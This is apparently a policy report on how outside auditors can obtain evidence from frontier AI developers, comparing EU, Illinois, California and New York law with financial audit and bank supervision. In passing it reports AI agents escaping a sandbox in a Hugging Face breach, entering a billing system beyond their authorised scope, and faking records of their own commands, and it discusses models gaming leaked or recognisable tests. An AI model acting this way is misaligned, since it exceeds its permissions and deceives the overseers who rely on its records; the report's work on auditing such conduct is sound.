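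The data available for queries may also be incomplete. According to an appendix by Anthropic, the pilot excluded customers on its business plans and those who connect their own software to Claude. This was a reasonable precaution for social research, but in an audit of whether agents had damaged customers' systems, the same exclusion could leave out many of the most important cases.

### Attested summaries and cryptographic proof

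If an auditor can't see a document, the developer can summarise it and have a senior manager attest that the summary is accurate. The manager then has a personal reason not to lie. But an accurate summary can still mislead, as some journal articles on antidepressant trials did. The auditor could ask an independent reader to compare ten randomly chosen summaries with the originals. If one summary in five were misleading, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one.

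Cryptography could replace some of this trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about data without revealing the data. For example, it can prove that a specific model achieved a certain test score while keeping the model's weights secret. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip, can run the auditor's test on the developer's model while keeping each side's material hidden from the other.

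Neither method is ready for a full audit of a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to become more efficient for very large calculations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Bucknall and colleagues describe an enclave demonstration that could run only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Cryptography also can't show that the data were complete. A developer could prove that 200,000 agent logs contain no violation while the 12,000 missing ones contain several.

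### What the auditor has to keep secret

Auditors also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them. Ten clean results drawn at random made the auditor in the earlier example 88% confident that the model was safe. If the developer had seen five of the tests and trained the model to pass them, only the other five would be informative, and the auditor should be 73% confident. If it had seen all ten, the auditor would be back at 50%. Leaked tests, like a model's ability to recognise tests, mainly weaken exculpatory evidence.

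Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and controlled their emissions properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers.

Auditors usually send their tests through the developer's own interface, where the developer could record them. OpenAI says it has offered assessors "zero-data retention where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could check whether a developer keeps such a promise. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set because they feared leaks.

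Some security measures could make this worse by showing the developer exactly what the auditor is testing. For example, the RUSI taskforce wants developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries and both sides to log and review sessions, which is sensible protection against distillation. The developer could assign the review to security staff who have no contact with the people training the model, and promise in the contract never to train on the tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect developers to resist this because it would mean giving up some control.

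Keeping tests secret from developers also has drawbacks. After an early audit by METR, then part of a group called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can offer much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving auditors more information about the model. They also propose that an accreditation body assess the evaluators, because outsiders can't judge the quality of secret tests.

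An auditor can also show the developer its tests once the results are final. The developer can then point out faulty tests, such as the impossible hacking exercises in the Hugging Face case, before the auditor publishes any failures those tests caused. The auditor will have to spend time and money writing new tests for its next audit.

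## What do current laws require developers to show auditors?

Outside auditors got nearly all of their access to frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026 through agreements that the companies were free to refuse. A law can take away that freedom, but a law that requires an audit may still leave the auditor short of evidence. Five questions show how much a law would help:

1. Must an audit happen?
2. May the auditor demand evidence of its own choosing?
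3. Must the developer volunteer evidence that undermines its claims as well as evidence that supports them?
4. Does the developer face a penalty for misleading the auditor?
5. Must the auditor report what it could not see?

No law on frontier AI gets a yes on all five questions. The table shows the law as of early December 2026. "Commission" means the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

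| Instrument and status | Audit required? | Evidence of the auditor's choice? | Duty to volunteer both sides? | Penalty for misleading the auditor? | Duty to report what it could not see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, the Commission's own powers (in force) | No, but the Commission may evaluate a model | Yes, if necessary | Mostly no; the Commission has to ask | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
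| EU AI Act, private auditors | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Model access only | No | None in the code | No, but the developer tells the Commission what access it gave |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force, platforms only) | Yes, every year | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, up to 6% of turnover | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" | Not to the auditor | Probably, up to $1 million the first time | Not expressly |
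| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | Some incidents and summaries, to the state | No auditor to mislead | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | No | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Some incidents, to the state | No auditor to mislead | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Promised only | No legal right | No legal duty | No legal penalty | No legal duty |

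### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents that the Act already requires it to keep, and for "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the developer is complying. The request must specify the information, state its purpose and set a deadline. The developer must answer and may do so through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they leave something out.

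The Commission could use this power to check whether a developer has disclosed all its safety tests. Suppose it asks for a list of every safety test begun on a model, including abandoned ones. A developer that ran twenty tests and lists ten has given an incomplete answer, even if all ten results are genuine. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the developer for the omission, whether it was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

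The Commission's requests can miss evidence that no one there thought to ask about. A developer asked about biological weapons tests doesn't have to mention in its answer that an agent got into the billing system. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but many records that would interest an auditor, such as a dismissed alert or a worried message from an engineer, are not serious incidents.

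Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model directly if documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate risks on a European scale, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may request access through an API, which lets software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers.

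None of these three articles mentions interviewing staff or entering offices. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but the developer would presumably choose who takes part. If an engineer knows that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend but nobody recorded it, the Commission may never find out.

The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026. Developers' answers go to the Commission, not to private auditors or the public. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a developer broke the law.

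Auditors such as METR or Apollo Research can use these powers only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts under Article 92. An appointed auditor would evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf, and a developer that refused its requests could be fined. The auditor would also answer to the Commission, so it might not be free to publish its findings.

### What European evaluators get from the code of practice

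The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and describes one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, and no more dangerous than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

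Once a model is on the market, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which addresses one of the main reasons evaluators keep tests secret. They also promise not to retaliate over published findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

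The code's time limit is better for evaluators than some of the contracts developers offered in late 2026. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, with no known deadline after which it may publish without approval. But the code's limit covers only models already on the market, so it would not let Transluce publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

The code mainly covers access to models. An evaluator couldn't rely on it to get the incident tickets or meeting minutes needed to check the claim that no agent acted outside its authorised scope. Signatories must send the Commission a report on each model, which describes the access and other resources their outside evaluators had. A Commission official can therefore learn, for example, that an evaluator had two days and no access to the model's chain of thought. The public may not learn this, because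 developers can publish a shorter version of the report, or none if publication isn't needed to deal with the risk.

### The stronger rule for online platforms

European law already gives private auditors of large online services much more access. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer oral and written questions, and they must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

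An auditor with these rights could enter the building, ask an engineer how her team handles alerts, and then ask for the alerts. If the company's president insisted on personally bringing the engineer to the interview, as happened at the factory in Seoul, the auditor could object that this was undue influence. The company might dispute which data are "relevant", but the article gives it no general permission to refuse on grounds of confidentiality. Instead, the article binds the auditor to professional secrecy.

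Article 37 is also the only provision in the table that directly requires an auditor to report a scope limitation. If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion, its report must explain why. A platform that withholds a dataset therefore can't count on readers assuming that the auditor saw everything. The Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules, including Article 37.

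The article doesn't expressly require platforms to point out unfavourable evidence, so a platform could still bury it among harmless files. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the resulting pressure, the Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result and doesn't let the same firm audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

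### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley compares the Illinois audits with those in Europe's Digital Services Act in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

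The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. A safety framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it fully might pass.

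A developer can't leave out awkward subjects entirely, because its framework must cover ten required subjects, including how it manages the risk of a model getting round oversight during internal use. If a developer promises in its framework that monitors will watch every agent with wide permissions, the auditor could ask for the monitors' coverage figures and the logs of the agents they missed. The auditor would find it harder to get evidence about a claim that no agent exceeded its scope if that claim appeared only in a press release and had no bearing on catastrophic risk.

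The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may forbid notes and copies. These limits are reasonable for sensitive documents, but a ban on notes would make it very hard to compare 300 agent logs with a job schedule.

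The Act has no procedure for settling what is "reasonably necessary". If an auditor wants six months of Slack messages and the developer offers two weeks, the auditor can't sue, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The auditor could complain to the attorney general, but the Act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and has no express exception for such a complaint. An auditor should probably insist on that exception in its contract.

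The Illinois Act's use of the word "materials" is another weakness, because it may not cover interviews. Europe's platform auditors can question people, but the Act doesn't mention interviews. It does require the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have any real power. That would be difficult to judge from an organisation chart, so an auditor has a reasonable argument that it needs to talk to those staff.

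Most of what the Act requires developers to disclose unprompted goes to the state, not the auditor. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The audit provisions don't require a developer to tell its auditor about an abandoned test or an internal objection that the auditor hasn't discovered.

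An employee could fill that gap, but the Act's whistleblower protection doesn't clearly cover employees who go to the auditor. It protects disclosures to the state, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues who can investigate, but doesn't list outside auditors. It also covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, although Illinois's general whistleblower law may help others. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a safety researcher might reasonably want clearer protection before telling an auditor where to look.

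The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer has followed its framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it probably covers lies to an auditor. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would have protected Anthropic when it gave METR a wrong first answer about how it had trained Claude Opus 4, assuming it had reasonable grounds for the answer at the time.

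Leaving out results without comment is harder to punish than falsely claiming to have shared them all. A developer that sends an auditor ten of its twenty results and says the set is complete has made a false statement. If it sends the ten without comment, the attorney general would have to argue that the selection was itself misleading, or that the auditor never got the access the Act requires.

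The list of violations that carry a penalty includes failing to have an audit performed "as required" but doesn't separately mention refusing access. An audit done without the necessary materials arguably isn't performed as required. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

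An Illinois audit report must describe the auditor's methods and "the nature of the information reviewed", but it doesn't have to list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and financial auditors have to disclose serious limits on the scope of their audits. But the Act doesn't specify which standards apply, and frontier AI auditing has few settled ones. A good auditor would still list refused requests in the report, which nothing forbids.

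The developer then publishes the report, after redacting trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, so far as it can without revealing that information. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy for the same reasons. An official deciding whether to sue might therefore be unable to read the most relevant passage.

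Illinois also bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest." METR would have little trouble meeting this requirement, but Accenture might have some because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

### California and New York

California came close to requiring audits twice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Mission Local. In 2025 its successor, SB 53, also included an audit requirement, delayed to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The bill no longer included the requirement when Newsom signed it that September.

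California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, according to the Cal OES website. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment has no summary to send. The state also has no auditor who could compare a summary with the original assessment.

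Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", which the state will recognise as qualified to assess AI, but it doesn't require developers to have an assessment. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January.

From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who sells certain AI audits in the state to be on a public register and meet independence rules, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The summary lists many duties for auditors but none that would require the audited company to show them anything. Legislators also weakened a rule that would have barred auditors from going to work for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, as the summary describes it, bars them from seeking or accepting a job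 there only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

These two laws could help if California ever requires audits, because the state will already have a register of auditors and some experience judging them. For now, even a well-qualified auditor in California has no special right to see a developer's logs.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on publication and incident reports. It has no audit requirement and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, no whistleblower provisions. As with Illinois's law, private parties can't sue under the act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

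### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

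The reason lies in the definition. It covers four kinds of event, which the Illinois Act shares:

| Event that a developer must report | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Nothing reported near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
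| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. The law excludes "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exclusion expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too broad a reading, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well its models could hack.

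There was some evidence of deception. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked records of their own commands, but they published this in late August, after Snow spoke. They also found few signs that the agents had tried to deceive people. Even if the agents faked the records to deceive OpenAI, the state would have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion was defensible, though the question was less clear-cut than his remark suggests.

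A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, because officials would soon stop reading the reports if they received one for every blocked login. But the law's definition of a reportable incident leaves out a near miss in which a developer loses control of hundreds of agents and nobody is hurt. Such an event is among the most incriminating evidence an auditor could see, because it reveals a failure of the controls before a disaster happens.

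The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one doesn't, the state receives nothing to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An auditor with the full list of incidents could check the borderline decisions.

Illinois would not have received a report either, because its law uses the same categories and only shortens the deadline. If the state's audits had already begun, an auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would have had grounds to ask how the company contained agents during tests. The European code of practice has a lower threshold for reporting. Its signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if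 nobody was injured.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would create records that an auditor could use, but the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't give auditors any right to see them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

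On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. The case shows that a developer's public safety claims can have legal consequences without an audit law, but only after something has gone wrong and a prosecutor has decided to act.

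### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law that requires audits of frontier AI. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the government license independent verification organisations and require large developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing could protect an auditor's independence, because a developer couldn't replace a critical auditor with someone sympathetic but unqualified. A licence alone wouldn't determine which records the auditor may see. Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) either, so it gives auditors no rights at present.

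To avoid duplicate audits, Illinois can let developers comply with a future federal law instead of the Illinois Act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as demanding. Congress could also override state law altogether, which would make this condition irrelevant.

Until then, the nearest thing to a national audit requirement is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Auditors can't enforce it in court. A company that advertised its commitment and then withheld evidence from its auditor might face a claim for misleading the public, much like the one Bonta has brought. But someone would first have to find out that the auditor had not seen the evidence, and the accord does not legally require the auditor to say so.

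## What do financial audit, bank supervision and medicines regulation offer?

Legislators who wanted to close these gaps could draw on the rules for financial auditors, bank examiners and medicines regulators, who already have legal ways of getting evidence that a company would rather keep to itself. People working on frontier AI have made two of these comparisons. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat refused access as financial auditors do, and Anthropic likens METR's team in its offices to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. This section applies the other rules to AI only as an illustration. A useful test case for all the rules is the claim that no AI agent acted outside its authorised scope last quarter.

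### The right to ask

Most large companies in the UK need an audit of their annual accounts. *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006) lets shareholders with at least 10% of the shares demand one even if the company is small enough to be exempt. The auditor reports to the company's shareholders under the *Companies Act 2006* (2006).

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives the auditor access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor may also require any officer or employee to provide the information and explanations it thinks necessary. OpenAI, by contrast, selects the employees who may discuss confidential matters with Apollo Research.

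The auditor can also question people who have left the company about relevant events that happened while they worked there. With a similar power, an AI auditor could question the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Prosecutors can't use people's answers against them in a criminal trial, unless the charge is misleading the auditor. Under the same rule, an engineer could admit to switching off a monitor for a weekend without giving prosecutors evidence to use against her at trial, although her employer might still dismiss her.

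Section 499 doesn't oblige anyone to disclose legally privileged information, so a UK auditor would have no right to see the lawyers' report that cleared the agent in the billing system. Anthropic's refusal to show METR privileged material is in line with financial audit practice, but its exclusion of customer data is not, because financial auditors routinely look at customers' invoices.

Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, punishable by a fine, unless a prompt answer wasn't reasonably practicable.

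An AI auditor with these powers might ask the head of infrastructure whether the logs of 200,000 agent sessions are complete. If she knows that the testing team often runs agents outside the usual tools and says yes without checking, her answer may be reckless. An honest mistake would not be an offence, so Anthropic's wrong first answer about how it trained Claude Opus 4 would probably not have broken the law. The law would need new wording to cover agent logs and abandoned tests, which are not "books, accounts and vouchers".

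### What directors must declare

A right to request information is little use to an auditor who doesn't know what exists, so section 418 of the Companies Act puts the burden on directors. The annual directors' report must state that, as far as each director is aware, there is no relevant audit information that the auditor lacks, and that each director has taken all the steps a director ought to take to find such information and make sure the auditor has it. A false statement can mean up to two years in prison for any director who knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was, and didn't take reasonable steps to stop the report from being approved.

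Before approving such a statement about the authorised-scope claim, a director would have to ask the heads of security and infrastructure whether any agent had been found in a system it wasn't authorised to access. If one of them mentioned the ticket about the billing system, the director would have to make sure the auditor knew about it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm something similar in 2025, but a false answer carried no legal penalty, and METR couldn't publish the answer it received.

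Section 418 covers only what directors know or could find out with reasonable care, so it can miss evidence that staff never report. For example, an engineer might abandon a test, keep the files in her own folder and never tell anyone senior.

An internal audit department could help directors find such files. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that would report to the board and, by design, have unrestricted access to internal information. It could audit models, the systems around them (such as logging and access controls) or governance. The authorised-scope claim mainly concerns the surrounding systems. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of those systems to go out of date more slowly than tests of a model, because new jailbreaks can make model tests outdated.

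Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team is less independent than an outside one, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. But an internal auditor could keep the list of tests and incidents that an outside auditor needs for a completeness check. The outside auditor could then check a sample of the list against other records.

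US law also forbids a listed company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. This prohibition is in section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the section. SEC rules also forbid officers and directors to omit a material fact if doing so makes what they told the auditor misleading.

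That rule would cover a developer that sent its auditor ten clean results and called them "our test results" when it had run twenty tests. Illinois's AI law also bans misleading statements, but it doesn't explicitly say that an omission can make a true statement misleading. The SEC has given the example of a company that threatens to cancel an auditor's contract over an accounting dispute. A developer would be doing much the same if it threatened to drop an evaluator from its next assessment unless the evaluator softened its report.

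### Evidence on both sides

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which auditors in many countries follow, also restrict how auditors use evidence. Under ISA 315, auditors must not design their initial search for risks in a way that favours evidence likely to support the company or excludes evidence likely to contradict it. Under ISA 330, they must consider all relevant evidence when they form an opinion, whether it supports or contradicts the company.

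If an AI auditor following these standards learned that a manager had approved the agent's access to the billing system, it would also have to ask when the manager gave the approval and whether other agents had gained access without approval. If the auditor interviewed the designers of the monitoring system, it should also interview people with reason to criticize that system.

Financial auditors must also record how they dealt with any information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter. The record stays in the auditor's files, where an inspector can read it. In the US, that inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

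Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't consider particularly relevant. That may well have been good judgement, and an inspector with access to METR's files could check the decision without publishing the claims.

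### What an auditor may conclude from a refusal

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This means concluding that the withheld evidence would have counted against the company. They cite ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105 as established practice, but neither standard provides for such an inference.

ISA 705 distinguishes between cases where an auditor has found that the accounts are wrong and cases where the auditor couldn't find out whether they are. It also distinguishes between problems confined to part of the accounts and "pervasive" ones.

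| What the auditor knows | Opinion under ISA 705 | Equivalent for the authorised-scope claim |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a material error, but it is not pervasive | Qualified ("except for" the error) | One agent broke into the billing system, and good evidence clears the others |
| The errors are material and pervasive | Adverse | Agents exceeded their scope in many systems |
| Evidence is missing, and the possible effect is material but not pervasive | Qualified ("except for" the possible effects) | The developer withheld the billing system's logs but supplied everything else |
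| Evidence is missing, and the possible effect is material and pervasive | Disclaimer (no opinion) | The developer withheld the job schedule, so the auditor can't tell whether any of the logs are complete |

A company's refusal to provide evidence can lead only to the last two outcomes, because an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. Similarly, under AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. An auditor that wrote "the agent broke into the billing system" because it hadn't seen the logs would be going well beyond either standard.

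Financial audit is an imperfect comparison because accounts can contain small errors and still be fair overall, whereas a single violation disproves the claim that no agent ever exceeded its scope. Auditors could give more useful opinions if developers made claims that allowed for some violations, such as that agents exceeded their scope in fewer than one session in 100,000.

In financial audit, management's refusal to provide a requested statement still counts as a kind of audit evidence under ISA 500. The guidance in ISA 705 says that a restriction imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. The auditor may therefore become more suspicious and do more work. If Brundage and colleagues mean only this by an adverse inference, the standards support them.

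A refusal to share evidence is more suspicious when the developer has no legitimate reason for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's billing logs contain evidence of a violation. If 60% of developers with a violation would refuse to show the logs, and so would 20% of those without one, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 75%. If the auditor has ruled out any legitimate reason, perhaps only 5% of developers without a violation would still refuse, and the probability rises to 92%. An auditor should therefore ask for a reason and check it, though even a 92% probability is not a finding that a violation occurred.

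Under ISA 705, an auditor should first ask management to lift any restriction it has placed on access to evidence. If management refuses, the auditor should tell the board (or whoever oversees management) and look for the same evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the effects of the missing evidence could be pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where it can, or disclaim an opinion. Brundage and colleagues would add independent mediation to settle disputes over access before they delay an audit.

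Under the auditing standard ISA 580, management must also confirm in writing that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on. If management refuses, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion, even if the other evidence looks good. An AI auditor could apply the same rule without alleging wrongdoing.

A disclaimer is serious for a company listed in the US, because the SEC doesn't accept accounts with one as properly audited. In a voluntary audit of a frontier developer, it may bring only a few days of bad press. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits a condition of selling AI to governments. A developer that would lose a government contract over a disclaimer would have a strong reason to hand over the billing logs.

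Financial audit standards might have ruled out some of the AI agreements. Under ISA 210, an auditor must turn down work if it believes a limit imposed by management will force it to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires the audit. If Apollo could see only one part of one model's training, as its head of research complained, it would have had to disclaim an opinion on all four of OpenAI's claims. Banning such work would also prevent useful pilots, so a better rule for AI might be to let the evaluator proceed but narrow the claims it reports on.

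UK law also makes it harder to end an audit quietly. Under section 519 of the Companies Act, an auditor that stops auditing a public interest company, such as a listed company or a bank, must give the company a statement of its reasons. By contrast, the developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn unnoticed.

### How Wirecard's auditor missed €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for years.

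Section 320 of Germany's Commercial Code entitled EY to inspect its client's books and assets, expressly including cash, and to demand any explanation it needed for a careful audit. A manager who gives an auditor false information can go to prison under section 331.

Much of the money was supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard in Asia. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about accounts said to contain up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The money was later supposed to be in two banks in the Philippines. During its audit of Wirecard's 2019 financial statements, EY learned that both banks considered the documents about the money false.

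EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and even a careful auditor can miss a fraud that outsiders help the company commit. But Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public interest companies for two years.

The Wirecard case also shows how a company can misuse a scope limitation. The company had hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate allegations of fraud. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether most of the disputed revenue existed, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. Wirecard announced that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Investors weren't convinced, and the share price fell by about a quarter that day.

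A developer could make a similar announcement if Apollo reported that it had too little access to reach a conclusion. A contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to quote the auditor's statement on missing evidence whenever it cites the audit.

An AI auditor should also get some evidence from outside the developer. In the authorised-scope example, the auditor compared the agent logs with the company's schedule of computing jobs, but someone who could alter the logs might be able to alter the schedule too. If the developer rents its computers, the auditor could ask the cloud provider directly how many hours it billed. ISA 505 requires financial auditors to keep control of such requests so that the company can't intercept or rewrite the answers. Google runs its own data centres, so an auditor there would have fewer outsiders to ask.

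### Bank examiners

Regulators station examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous behaviour early, because these banks understand their own risks better than any outsider. According to Clubic, Anthropic defends its agreement with METR by comparing it to this arrangement, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The table compares METR's position with that of examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US.

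| | OCC examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | A contract with Anthropic |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The OCC | Anthropic |
| Power to question staff | Yes, under oath if necessary | Anthropic encourages staff to talk |
| Customers' records | Open to the examiner | Excluded |
| Obstruction | A crime, with up to five years in prison | No specific offence |
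| What follows a bad finding | The OCC can order changes and impose fines | METR can publish |
| Publication | Mostly confidential | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

Bank examiners differ from external auditors of frontier AI mainly in their legal power. Federal law lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank", and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings. An examiner with this power who was checking the authorised-scope claim could open any log and question the engineer who wrote the billing ticket. METR may be able to do nearly as much at Anthropic today, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

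The number of reviewers matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank supervision is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades, while METR has six people at Anthropic.

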